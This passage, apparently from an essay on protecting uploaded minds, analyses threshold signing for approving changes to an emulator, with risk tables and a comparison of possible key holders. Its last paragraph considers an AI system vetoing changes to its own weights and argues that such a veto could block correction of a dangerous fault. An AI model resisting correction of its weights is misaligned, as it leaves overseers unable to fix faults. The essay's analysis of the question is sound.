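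### Three signatures out of five

Dividing the signing power would protect a mind against one dishonest or frightened signer. In the simplest version, five holders have separate keys, and the hardware accepts a new emulator only if at least three have signed it. Alternatively, each holder can have a share of one secret key, and any three can produce a signature together without ever assembling the whole key. The hardware then needs to check only one ordinary signature.

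Suppose an attacker compromises each holder independently with probability 0.1. The chance that three or more are compromised is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0081 + 0.00045 + 0.00001 = 0.00856

or about one in 117, compared with one in ten for a single signer. But holders can also die, lose their keys or refuse to cooperate. If three of the five are gone, the remaining two can't approve a repair. Give each holder an independent 10% chance of being lost as well, and the number of signatures required trades one danger against the other:

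| Signatures required, out of five | Chance that an attacker can approve a program | Chance that nobody can approve a repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the holders are compromised independently. All five might keep their keys in the same model of security chip, live under the same government, or rely on one laboratory's review of the program. Suppose there is also a 2% chance of a single event, such as a flaw in that chip or a court order covering all of them, that compromises at least three holders at once. The total risk becomes 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00856, or about 2.8%. Most of that risk comes from the common event, and adding more holders of the same kind would hardly reduce it. Holders in rival countries with hardware from different makers would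 reduce it much more, though they might find it harder to agree on an urgent repair.

The risk also grows over time. If each holder has a 0.1 chance of compromise each year, and a stolen key stays stolen, then after ten years the chance that any given holder has lost control of their key is 65%, and the chance that an attacker has three or more keys is about 77%. Replacing the keys or shares every year reduces the ten-year risk to about 8%, because an attacker then has to compromise three holders within the same year. For as long as the mind runs, either the hardware must recognise each new set of keys, or the holders must together refresh their shares of the old key.

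### Who should hold the signing power

| Holder | Best reason to choose it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | It knows the hardware and can repair faults quickly | An order, a sale or a dishonest owner exposes every mind at once |
| Host | It is on the spot when something breaks | It is the party that the hardware is meant to keep out |
| Mind | It has the most at stake | A captor can threaten, rewind or edit it |
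| Guardian | They can act from outside when the mind is paused or captive | They may die, lose interest or take a bribe |
| Court | It can hear both sides and give public reasons | It may be slow, or serve a hostile government |

The host is the worst choice to hold the keys, because letting it approve programs would cancel the protection. The vendor is probably the most convenient choice, and most current devices work this way. But the 2016 order and Crypto AG both involved a vendor whose approval alone was enough. It would be better if the vendor wrote repairs and somebody else had to approve them.

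A mind's consent should probably be necessary for most changes to its own emulator, as a patient's is for most operations. But consent alone shouldn't be enough, since a captor can obtain it by force. If changes also required approval from three of five outside reviewers, an attacker would have to coerce the mind and corrupt three reviewers. An edited mind might consent to anything, so the reviewers would also need some way to compare it with its earlier self.

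This rule fails when the emulator breaks and the mind can't answer. Someone else must then be able to approve a repair, and a guardian the person chose before uploading seems the natural candidate. But a hostile host can break the emulator deliberately to trigger this emergency rule, so it has to be almost as strict as the ordinary one. It could require approval from the guardian and four of the five reviewers, and permit only repairs that leave the stored s and p unchanged.

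A court is better suited to disputes than to routine repairs. It could replace a guardian who had died, or authorise an inspection when there was evidence of abuse. But a 30-day hearing could last a lifetime for a fast emulation, so a judge might need the power to pause the emulation, with its consent where possible. A government also controls its courts to some degree, so a mind that feared its government would want at least some of its reviewers abroad.

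AI systems complicate the case for requiring the mind's consent. Petrie and colleagues include loss of human control over AI among the dangers their hardware might reduce. An AI that could veto every change to its own weights could block the correction of a dangerous fault. People broadly understand the motives a human emulation starts with, but an AI's motives may be what needs repair. For an AI system with plausible interests, a safer starting point than a veto might be a guardian who could contest a change and make the developer justify it to an independent body.
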